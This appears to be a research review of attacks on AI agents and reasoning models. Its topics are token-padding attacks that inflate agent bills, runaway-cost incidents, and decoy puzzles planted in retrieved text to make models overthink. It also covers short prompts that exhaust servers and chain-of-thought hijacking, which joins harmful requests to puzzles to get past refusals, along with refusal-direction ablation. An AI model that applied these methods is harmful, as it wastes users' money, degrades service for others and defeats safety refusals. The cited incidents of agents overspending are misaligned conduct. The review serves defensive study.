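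| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 times | $0.02 to $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 times | $0.01 to $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 times | $0.19 to $1.01 |

The factors are far below 14,293 because the baseline is a complete normal request, which is already large for a working assistant. A lower factor doesn't necessarily mean a lower bill, since Claude's factor was less than a third of Gemini's but its bill was more than three times as high. The user would have paid about a dollar for Claude's run, which ended without the headlines.

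The skill required the agent to write out long sequences of numbers, which should have made output the main expense. Gemini and DeepSeek avoided much of this output by writing a small script to produce the numbers. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, but its input grew sixteenfold because every step sent the accumulated history back to the model.

More than 90% of the input in the longest runs came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, Claude's increase in input cost would fall from 5.1 times to about 3.1 times. Gemini's would stay at about 16.4 times, because the cached share was the same with and without the attack. The dollar amounts in the table ignore the discount, so actual bills would be lower.

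Dong and colleagues also point to costs that they didn't measure systematically. OpenClaw includes the instructions of every enabled skill in every model call, even when the skill is irrelevant to the user's request. A long instruction file therefore makes every session more expensive. OpenClaw can also run tasks on a schedule, so a costly skill may run unattended all night.

### Who bears the loss

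Under metered access, the model provider charges the account holder for each token. If the shop owner gives the agent a key to their own account, the owner pays for any extra text an outsider adds to a tool's output. Prepaid credit caps the loss, but the agent stops working when the credit runs out.

The people whose software allowed the loss usually pay nothing. Khan (2026) notes in *Token Budgets* that the person running the agent gets the bill, even when the agent's framework has no spending limit. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of the MCP toolkit for Python, who closed the report and replied that the host application is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model's context. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a shop owner who installs a ready-made agent wrote neither the toolkit nor the host, and still gets the bill.

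Under a flat subscription, the company that sells the agent bears the loss, because it collects a fixed fee from the customer but pays a model provider by the token. Yu and colleagues describe a scenario in which a malicious customer exploits this difference, paying the same fee for 200 calls as for five. The attacked sessions in Zhang and colleagues' study cost $0.82 on average, so 37 of them would use up a $30 monthly fee.

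Vendors can limit their losses with a usage quota, but this shifts part of the loss back to the subscriber. If a malicious tool prolongs a customer's session, the vendor pays for the tokens and the customer loses some of the month's allowance. For someone who depends on the agent for work, losing access may matter more than the money.

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't pay per token. It has already paid for the hardware, so a runaway session costs little beyond electricity while there is spare capacity. When the machines are busy, the session takes processing time and memory from other users, who wait longer or get errors. If the organisation rents machines and has set them to scale up automatically, it pays for the extra capacity, as it would in serverless computing.

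### Bills that people have received

The best-documented runaway bills come from accidents. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial services company was using an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts when the agent came across a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the value failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

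That is roughly $3.33 per call, about as much as the most expensive whole session in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The calls must have been very large, or they used paid services other than the model.

An agent that can rent equipment can spend money without using many tokens, so a limit on tokens alone would do little to prevent losses like the one Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. An agent told to scan a hobbyists' network rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud service, when one costing $5 to $10 a month would have been enough. After 24 hours the bill was $6,531. Amazon absorbed most of the loss by reducing the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations towards the rest.

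Reports of smaller losses are easier to find. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a weekend loss that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, called "pretty annoying". Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their expected cost, from public bug reports on 21 projects between 2023 and early 2026. In the largest, one user lost about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days because of a loop involving compaction in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and at least ten other reports described the same fault.

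Khan searched for projects with cost controls or complaints about cost, using terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The collection therefore shows that the problem recurs in independently built software, but not what share of agents it affects. Khan found no case in which somebody prevented the overrun before a user had paid. This is unsurprising, because the collection was built largely from complaints and users rarely report a limit that worked.

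Criminals also cause large model bills by stealing login details and running models on the victim's account, which doesn't require manipulating an agent or its tools. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a warning about these attacks from Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group. In some cases the charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day.

None of these bills resulted from an attacker prolonging an agent's session, and nobody has measured how often such attacks happen. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack on serverless systems. Zhang and colleagues explicitly leave open how common their attack is and why anyone would carry it out.

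Motive may be part of the explanation. A thief with stolen access gets computing power to use or sell, while someone who pads a tool's output gains nothing directly except harm to the victim. But padding attacks would also be hard to recognise. The account holder would see valid credentials, an approved tool and a higher bill, as they might after a bug or a busy month.

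## How can an input make a reasoning model think for far too long?

The agents in the previous section ran up bills by making many calls, but a single call can also become expensive if the model writes a very long chain of thought before it answers. Yu and colleagues treat attacks that cause this as a separate group because the extra work happens inside one response instead of across repeated tool calls. For example, the shop's agent might open a bug report that contains a logic puzzle, reason about the puzzle for several minutes, and then make the correct repair.

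### Why some questions take so much longer

A chain of thought ends when the model produces a marker that closes the reasoning. The model predicts that marker as it predicts any other token, so the length depends on the input and on what the model has written so far. A cap set by the provider or a full context window can end the response sooner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, express this as

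generated tokens = min(cap, context window − input, natural stopping point)

An attacker tries to push the natural stopping point as far out as possible.

Even without an attack, how long a model reasons varies widely between tasks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 generated an average of 791 tokens on short factual questions and 18,136 on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. How hard people find a problem is a poor guide to how long a model will reason about it. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, found that o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but 21,080 on Sudoku. They suggest that Sudoku takes longer because it has many small steps that a model can check, so the model keeps finding mistakes and going back.

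A careless question can also make a model think for too long. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research by Fan and colleagues in which models kept repeating their reasoning when a question lacked a necessary premise, instead of declining to answer. The shop's owner could cause this by asking for "the library we agreed on" in a new session that contains no such agreement.

Length also varies between attempts at the same question. Nemotron-3, an open model from NVIDIA, averaged 4,464 tokens on Liu and colleagues' factual questions. The longest and shortest of three attempts at the same question differed by about 7,700 tokens on average, so one unusually long response is weak evidence of an attack.

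Each extra token costs something because the model processes the whole input in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token it generates. Liu and colleagues approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ k × (input + reasoning + answer)

where k is the cost per token. At an illustrative $15 per million output tokens and 50 tokens per second, DeepSeek-R1's average factual answer would cost about 1 cent and take 16 seconds. Its average competition answer would cost 27 cents and take six minutes. The formula understates the cost of long responses, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. The server also keeps stored results for every token in memory until the response ends, which leaves less memory for other users' requests.

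### From sponge examples to decoy problems

Attacks of this kind are older than reasoning models. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. The paper's abstract reports that these inputs, called sponge examples, increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. *How to jam neural networks*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that earlier attacks had targeted integrity or confidentiality, whereas sponge examples target availability. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a single sponge input slowed a commercial translation service from about one millisecond to several seconds.

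Some later attacks on language models tried to suppress the token that ends a response. They required access to the model's internals and tended to produce meaningless prompts. Liu and colleagues tested prompts from one of these attacks, Engorgio, on ten recent models without access to their internals. The responses were shorter on average than responses to ordinary factual questions, and a filter caught all the prompts.

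OverThink, first released in February 2025, uses a meaningful problem instead. The attacker places it in material that an application will retrieve, such as a web page or a code repository. The surrounding text gives the model a reason to solve the problem while still answering the user's question. Because many providers hide the chain of thought, the user sees a normal answer and may never learn about the extra work. The attacker needs to control some of the retrieved text and query the target model or a similar one, but doesn't need access to the target model's internals.

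Kumar and colleagues tested nine models. The largest increases were on o1, whose reasoning grew from 570 to 7,150 tokens (a factor of 13) on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, and from 160 to 7,440 tokens (a factor of 46) on SQuAD, which asks about short passages. The factor is larger on SQuAD because its questions need less reasoning without an attack, while the amount of reasoning under attack was almost the same on both.

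The answers mostly stayed correct. On FreshQA, o1's accuracy rose from 91% to 95%, and on SQuAD it stayed at 100%. But Grok's accuracy on SQuAD fell from 100% to 90%, and Claude 3.7's on a set of murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%. With 50 to 100 questions per set, differences of a few points could be chance, though a 14-point drop is less likely to be.

The same decoy text can work on many pages, but it is more effective when an attacker adapts it to a specific page. On FreshQA, a generic decoy made GPT-5 reason 6.4 times as much, while one that the researchers fitted to the page and improved through automated search made it reason 27.7 times as much. The adapted decoy was also easier to notice, because some answers mentioned it.

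Kumar and colleagues also put decoys in the files of three coding agents. Reasoning grew by up to 4.3 times in Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. The maximum of 17 times given in the abstract doesn't appear in the detailed results. All the agents' programs still passed their tests. In Codex and Claude Code, most of the extra tokens were ordinary output rather than reasoning, partly because the agents wrote more files to solve the decoy. Claude Code's reasoning grew by only about 400 tokens, while its other output grew by about 8,000.

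The researchers conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but their results show only that newer models remain vulnerable, not that each generation is worse than the last. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used more tokens than Claude 3.7 (3,900 versus 1,710), and GPT-5 used more than o3-mini on FreshQA (3,610 versus 2,180). On SQuAD, however, GPT-5 used fewer than o3-mini (2,940 versus 4,900).

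### Short prompts sent by a customer

In ReasoningBomb, the attacker is a customer who sends the prompts. The ideal victim is a provider that charges a flat fee and limits the number of messages, because each message then costs the attacker almost nothing extra. Short prompts suit the attack because they are cheap to send and look like ordinary questions.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to write such prompts. Measuring the length of the reasoning directly would take longer as the prompts improved, so they trained a small program to predict it from the internal state of an open model that has just read the prompt. The attacker needs full access to that open model, but only ordinary access to the target.

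The team tested the prompts on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In the version with the shortest prompts, an average of 60 input tokens produced 17,096 output tokens, about 15 times as many as a factual question. AIME problems averaged 11,926 tokens, so an attacker could get about 70% of that output just by submitting existing competition problems. The attack's resemblance to ordinary hard questions also makes it hard to detect. On one model, a combination of filters on the prompt and the start of the response flagged only 1.6% of the attacks.

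*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, assumes an attacker with even less access, who sends prompts to a service and sees only the responses. A search program repeatedly changes a 20-token prompt and keeps the changes that lengthen the output. The researchers estimate that finding a successful prompt cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1 and 44 cents on one of OpenAI's models.

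They tested eight models and counted a prompt as successful when the output reached their limit of 4,096 tokens. That is less than a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 wrote on a typical AIME problem, so these tests don't demonstrate the "infinite thinking" of the paper's title. One of the eight, Llama 3.2, isn't a reasoning model, which suggests that the attack exploits long output in general. The prompts also transferred poorly, usually producing fewer than 800 tokens on models unrelated to the one they were made for.

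### What happens to everyone else on the server

Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight A100 processors that handled one request at a time. Ordinary users sent short factual questions, and the researchers replaced up to 10% of these with attack prompts. When 10% of requests were malicious and responses were capped at about 32,000 tokens, the attacks took 64.3% of the computing time, and ordinary requests completed per minute fell from 8.52 to 4.28. Even when 1% of requests were malicious, they took 20.7% of the time.

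The simulation probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial service. Large providers process many requests together, so one long response doesn't delay all the requests behind it. Real users also ask hard questions, so the attack prompts would take up a smaller share of the processing time.

ThinkTrap tested its attack on a real but small self-hosted server, with four older consumer graphics cards and a model of 8 billion parameters. The server received ten attack prompts a minute and allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. Unfinished responses accumulated in memory until it ran out after about 80 prompts, or eight minutes, and many requests failed.

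In the paper's abstract, the claim that the attack can cut throughput to 1% of normal comes right after a mention of commercial services, but the researchers measured this drop only on their own machines. The tests on commercial services measured only response length, as Zhang and colleagues also point out. Ten prompts a minute wouldn't exhaust the memory of a provider with thousands of processors, although many accounts working together could have a larger effect.

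### Agents that are correct but late

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) applies decoy problems to agents. A short planted text leads the agent to open a page that the attacker controls. The page contains a demanding problem and encourages the agent to reason at length in later steps. Because the host includes the page in every later input, one visit can slow down the rest of the task.

An agent running on Llama 3.1 70B normally took 30 seconds per task on a simulated shopping site. Under attack it took 325 seconds, while its accuracy rose from 95% to 96%. Agents for email and for operating a computer slowed by similar factors. Each setting had only 50 tasks, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. *OTora*'s summary for the ICML 2026 conference calls a shopping agent "effectively broken" if it takes several minutes to add an item to a cart.

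The strongest results require full access to the model's internals, which an attacker has only for open models. With that access, the complete attack worked on an estimated 87% of shopping tasks. It worked on 48% with GPT-3.5, which the researchers could only query.

The attack also takes a lot of computation to prepare. By default, the program tailors both the planted text and the problem to a single task. On GPT-3.5, finding one problem took 900 complete runs of the agent and almost 19 million tokens, far more than the victim would lose on that task. An attacker would have to reuse the result many times before the victim's losses exceeded the tokens spent on preparation. But when the researchers reused planted text from one shopping task on 50 others, the success rate on Llama fell from 87% to 31%.

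### Bills, delays and missing answers

Long reasoning can increase someone's bill, slow the service for other users, or hit a limit before the model gives an answer. Each study covers only some of these harms.

| Attack | Higher bill | Slower service for other users | Answers lost to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | Counted reasoning tokens | Not measured | Not measured |
| ReasoningBomb | Counted output tokens | Simulated on one server | Not measured |
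| ThinkTrap | Counted output tokens, up to 4,096 | Measured on the researchers' own servers | Not measured |
| OTora | Counted reasoning tokens | Not measured, only the delay to the agent's own user | Counted ordinary tasks that a monitor ended early |

No study reports what a victim paid. As with long sessions, the account holder bears the cost, or the vendor does if it charges flat fees.

A reasoning model reasons before it answers, so if a response is limited to 4,000 tokens and the reasoning uses them all, the user gets no answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may then pay for an incomplete or empty response, but they didn't measure how often this happens. For the shop's owner, an empty response could be worse than a slow one, especially if the host sends the same request again.

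### Reasoning budgets

A reasoning budget limits how many tokens a model can use in its chain of thought. It is the only defence here that firmly limits how much computation a response can use, whatever the input contains. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, lowering the cap on the whole response from about 32,000 to about 4,000 tokens cut the attackers' share of computing time from 64.3% to 27.4%.

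A cap on reasoning tokens is difficult to set because hard legitimate questions also need long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 18,136 tokens on AIME competition problems and 20,195 on the shortest ReasoningBomb prompts. A cap of 20,000 would barely affect the attack, while a cap of 4,000 would stop the model before it answered most of the AIME problems. The user may then get no answer, or a guess based on unfinished work.

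Even a severe cap on output length may not protect a small server. In ThinkTrap's tests, a four-card server still slowed down considerably when outputs were limited to 256 tokens, but it stayed stable at 128 tokens, which is about a paragraph.

A host can also base the limit on past behaviour instead of using a fixed number. OTora measured the reasoning in ordinary runs and ended a task if the reasoning in any step exceeded the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. At 1.5 standard deviations, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 58%, but only 72% of ordinary tasks finished, partly because one long step is enough to end a task. If 7% of ordinary steps exceed the limit, a task with five steps has about a 30% chance of being stopped. The attacks that got through still multiplied reasoning by 9.2, because they spread it across several steps.

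A server can also share its time more fairly without cutting off long responses. The ThinkTrap team tested a scheduler that lets each request generate a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, and then moves it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against a single attacker, while a detector for repeated phrases only delayed the service's collapse. But long legitimate responses took longer, and the researchers expect that several attackers at once could still fill the queue.

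### Screening what the model reads

Screening can remove a decoy before it reaches the model, but ordinary safety filters don't check for puzzles. Kumar and colleagues tried three products that detect harmful content or prompt injection, and none flagged their attack.

They then had GPT-4o remove everything irrelevant to the user's question. This removed a decoy woven into the page, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, probably because useful facts were removed too. With a generic decoy, the extra reasoning remained and none of the answers were correct. Having a model paraphrase the page worked better. It reduced the increase in reasoning from a factor of 6 to 0.5 for the generic decoy and held it to 1.5 for the woven-in one. The accuracy figures are very rough. Without any defence, accuracy was 60% before the attack and 100% during it, which suggests that the test used only a handful of questions.

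OTora reports a similar trade-off with a filter that scores each page for relevance. A strict setting reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 48%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary shopping tasks from 95% to 64%. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't use a puzzle. It plants contradictory documents in the collection a model searches, so that the model reasons at length about which to believe. A filter that removed every contradiction would also hide real disagreements between sources.

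Screening adds another model call, and if the safety filter is a language model, an attacker can slow it down with long or demanding inputs.

### Less reasoning for easy questions

Many providers let developers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, so a host can use a low setting for simple requests and a high one for difficult work. Kumar and colleagues recommend choosing the setting based only on the user's question, because retrieved text could otherwise trick the host into selecting the high one. They didn't test this defence, but under it, if the shop's owner asked which tests failed, the agent would run on the low setting even if the test log contained a Sudoku.

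It would do little against ReasoningBomb, where the question itself is the puzzle. It can also allow too little reasoning for a short question that depends on a complicated document. Less reasoning may also weaken safety. With its reasoning setting on low, GPT-oss-120b responded much less safely to harmful aims scattered across several passages.

Developers can also train a model to be brief, for example by giving correct answers a higher reward when they use fewer tokens. None of the four teams tested this, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest how it might help. GPT-5 averaged 2,222 tokens on AIME problems, about an eighth of DeepSeek-R1's total, and 9,746 on the shortest attack prompts. The attack therefore used less than half as many tokens as on DeepSeek-R1, and it stood out far more from legitimate hard questions. A budget of 6,000 tokens would let GPT-5 finish a typical competition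 problem but cut off a typical attack. However, a model trained too hard for brevity may stop before it has found its own mistakes, and some legitimate problems will always need more tokens than is typical.

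## Can long harmless reasoning make a model comply with a harmful request?

In chain-of-thought hijacking, a user exploits a model's long reasoning to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. The user joins a harmful request to a harmless puzzle, and after reasoning about the puzzle for several minutes, the model often complies with the request.

### Why developers expected reasoning to help

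In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A reasoning model can write out what a request would lead to and which rule covers it before responding, while a model without a chain of thought has to start its refusal right after reading the request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) describe the hope behind such methods, which is that more reasoning will make a model comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones.

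Some results fit this expectation. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation, and they succeeded much less often against the same model when its thinking mode was on. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest attack success rate, at 42%, while every attack succeeded against Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3.

Fu and colleagues, who scattered harmful aims across long documents, also found that reasoning helped. With 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, GPT-oss-20b responded safely 7% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 60% at the medium one and 76% at the highest. The share of responses in which the model failed to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%, and the share in which it gave a warning but still complied fell from 20.3% to 10.0%.

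### Success rates on 2025 models

Zhao, Fu and colleagues reported the opposite in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (October 2025, later revised). They first ran a small test on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The model complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned naturally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

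These differences are too large to be due to chance. But s1-32B complied with half the requests even under normal conditions, so its refusals were already weak. The condition with the longest reasoning also used a different prompt.

In the main attack, a second model writes a puzzle that contains the harmful request and revises it based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned. The attacker needs no access to the target's internals. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with those of three earlier attacks on reasoning models, which they reran on 100 HarmBench requests.

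| Target model | Chain-of-thought hijacking | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 44% | 60% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 25% | 65% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 60% | 66% | 61% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 22% | 11% | 5% |

The attack also succeeded on every request with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking resisted best in the TEMPEST tests, so a model whose reasoning protects it from one attack can still comply with every request under another.

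Sample size is a minor concern, because a measured rate of 94% on 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 88% to 97%. The judging is a bigger concern, because Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which attacks had succeeded but was also one of the targets and Zhao and colleagues' example of a model that writes the puzzles. They acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate or underestimate refusals. That risk may be higher here, because the harmful part of the answer is embedded in a puzzle and could be too vague to help anyone do harm.

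The rates are also for an attacker who can revise the prompt after each refusal, so they don't show how often a single message would work. Because the comparison leaves out the plain requests, it doesn't show how much the attack adds to each model's ordinary rate of compliance.

All these models date from 2025, and developers have had time to respond. Zhao and colleagues gave details of the attack to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing. The success rates they reported are therefore a poor guide to how current models would behave.

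### Refusal as a direction

Zhao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to refusal dilution, in which the internal signal behind a refusal weakens as the harmless reasoning gets longer. To test this, they first needed a way to measure the signal.

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple subtraction can isolate the part of the activation linked to refusal. Researchers record activations for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and take the difference:

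refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one would give (2, 0). Scaled to length 1, this is the refusal direction, v = (1, 0).

For any new activation h, the refusal component is the projection h · v, which measures how far h extends in the direction v. If h is (2.5, 4), the component is 2.5. Researchers can remove the component, which leaves (0, 4), or increase it, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

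Zhao and colleagues tested both removing and adding a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. They compared directions from different layers and token positions and chose the one whose removal weakened refusals most. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it while the model processed harmless requests, such as everyday writing tasks, lowered compliance from 94% to 1%.

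The direction therefore has a strong causal effect on refusal in this model. But neither test involved puzzles, so they don't show that long reasoning acts on the same signal.

### The signal during a long puzzle

Zhao and colleagues varied only the length of the reasoning. They had Qwen3-14B reason about a puzzle for 47,000 tokens, then cut material from the middle to make versions of 31,000, 21,000, 11,000, 3,000 and 1,000 tokens. They placed each version after the same puzzle and one of three kinds of request: harmless, openly harmful, or harmful and wrapped in a simple jailbreak.

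For both kinds of harmful request, the refusal component fell as the reasoning grew longer, mostly in the later layers. It barely changed for harmless requests. The pattern was similar but weaker in GPT-OSS-20B between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

This is the best evidence for an effect of length, because the puzzle and the request stayed the same. But Zhao and colleagues measured the signal at the last token of the puzzle reasoning, and it could recover once the model starts reasoning about the request. They also don't report whether the model refused less often after 47,000 tokens than after 1,000.

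Ri and colleagues compared the internal states of runs that ended in refusal with those of runs that ended in compliance. The two groups were easy to tell apart at the start of the reasoning, much harder in the middle, and easier again at the end. They saw this pattern without adding a puzzle, so a weak signal partway through the reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the model will comply.

### Attention to the request

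Any long text takes attention away from the request, but Zhao and colleagues looked for a more specific change. They measured how much attention the model's latest token gave to the harmful request and divided it by the attention it gave to the puzzle in the prompt:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request ÷ attention to the puzzle

In the experiment, the ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about 17%. The puzzle therefore gained attention relative to the request. This would not happen if longer reasoning only spread attention more thinly, because both amounts would shrink in proportion. For example, if the request got 1.9% of the attention and the puzzle 10%, halving both would leave the ratio at 0.19. The drop suggests that the subject of the reasoning matters, since reasoning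 about the request itself might raise the ratio.

The drop was modest, and the test covered much shorter reasoning than the 47,000 tokens in the other experiment. The drop was clearest in layers 15 to 35, so the researchers selected the 60 attention heads in those layers whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Switching off six of these heads weakened the refusal component more than switching off six random heads. Heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in deeper layers.

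The selected heads evidently help maintain the refusal signal. But disabling a head is a more drastic change than making it attend slightly less to a request, and the researchers again measured the signal instead of the model's answers. A more direct test would restore attention to the request during an attack and check whether the model refuses again. Zhao and colleagues suggest restoring attention as a possible defence but didn't try it.

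### Length, disguise and persistence

The success rates can't show that length causes the compliance, because the attack changes several things at once. It presents the harmful request as part of a puzzle, which makes the request look less harmful. It revises the prompt after each refusal, which would help many kinds of attack. It also includes a cue that directs the model towards its final answer. In the abstract published in November 2025, Zhao and colleagues said that reasoning can become a way to jailbreak a model "when combined with final-answer cues". The revised abstract doesn't mention the cue, but the attack still uses it.

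The paper's own test on GPT-5-mini suggests that these other ingredients explain much of the attack's success. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests per setting, the results differ by at most four successes, which could easily be chance. If longer reasoning were the main cause, high effort should have given the attacker a clear advantage. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting is not the same as the length of the reasoning. At minimal effort, the model might also have worked through the puzzle in its visible answer.

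*Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) tested a related attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded 90% of the time when response length was limited and 100% of the time when it wasn't. The answers were much less harmful with the limit, so length may affect how useful a harmful answer is more than whether the model gives one.

Fu and colleagues' experiment separates disguise from length more clearly, although the added text was part of the input, not the model's own reasoning. On average, hiding the aim weakened safety far more than adding text did, though results for hidden aims varied widely between models. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded safely 75–82% of the time, depending on how the researchers had split up the request, compared with 42–58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11–17% for Gemini 3 Pro. Added text also made some models less safe on plain requests. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of safe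 responses to these fell from 100% with no added text to 55%.

Ri and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length alone on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. They made the models reason for longer by blocking the token that ends the reasoning. The extra reasoning made little difference to how often the models complied or refused.

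That result conflicts with the simplest version of refusal dilution, in which any extra reasoning weakens refusal. It is compatible with a narrower version, in which reasoning about an unrelated puzzle weakens refusal, because these models had no such puzzle to solve. An experiment could settle this by placing the same plain request after harmless puzzles of different lengths and counting the refusals, then repeating the test with a disguised request.

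### What the reasoning is about

*Beyond a Single Direction*, which Yang, Meier and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, provides some of the best evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. They chose 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, always refused. They then pushed the model's activations away from refusal while keeping, deleting or replacing its chain of thought.

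| Chain of thought | Activations pushed away from refusal? | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten by the model during the push | Yes | 94% |
| The same rewritten text | No | 48% |

The push overcame fewer than half the refusals when the original reasoning was left in place. It worked better when that reasoning was deleted, so the original text had been supporting the refusal. When the model could write new reasoning during the push, it complied almost every time.

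The last row is the most informative because only the text of the reasoning differs from the first row. The researchers stopped altering the activations but kept the new reasoning, and the model still complied with 48% of requests it had always refused. Yang, Meier and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to stress ethical objections and the rewritten reasoning left them out, but they didn't check this across all the samples. They also didn't match the two texts for length, and they tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

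Training seems to affect whether more reasoning makes a model more likely to comply or to refuse. Ri and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning up to its natural length. With more reasoning, three of their four models tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which may explain the difference. Contrary to the original hope, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones.

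Reasoning that appears to weigh up a request may have little influence on the answer. Ri and colleagues found that in 15–34% of runs, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Between 71% and 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and sampled eight answers, the answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse.

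These results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Reasoning about a request can bring up grounds for refusing it, which even a long puzzle does not provide. Zhao and colleagues' measurements indicate that length may still add to the effect by moving attention further from the request, but nobody has shown how much of the attack's success depends on this.

It is also unclear whether ordinary work has a similar effect. The shop's agent might reason about date formats for an hour before it receives a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues' results don't show that this would make the agent more likely to comply, because their attack used a puzzle written to carry the request.

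### A gradual decline or a sudden drop

Refusal dilution describes a gradual loss. Other researchers have found sudden drops in the refusal signal, but they disagree about where these occur.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In models with poor safety records, the score rose early in the reasoning and then stayed high, which suggests that the models had recognised the harm. The score then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and begin the answer. Models that were better at refusing showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so the reasoning contributed to the failure even though the score stayed high for most of it.

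*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three small DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. While reading a harmful request, the reasoning models produced a refusal signal that partly matched that of the chat models. At the first token of the response, the reasoning models' signal fell, while the chat models' stayed strong. On the researchers' scale, the gap widened by 189% in one pair of models but only 20% in another.

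One experiment tested whether the start of the reasoning affects compliance by forcing it to begin with a single safety-related word. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, this cut compliance from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in another. An eight-token phrase reduced compliance less than the single word did in both models.

Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome can largely be predicted at the start of the model's reasoning. They trained a classifier on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of request. The first word alone predicted the outcome much less accurately, which fits the finding in *First Token Matters* that most responses began with a word like "Okay" even when they ended in refusal.

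| Study | Where the refusal signal falls | Was there a long puzzle? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gradually, as the puzzle reasoning grows | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | At the last few tokens of the reasoning | No |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | At the first token of the response | No |

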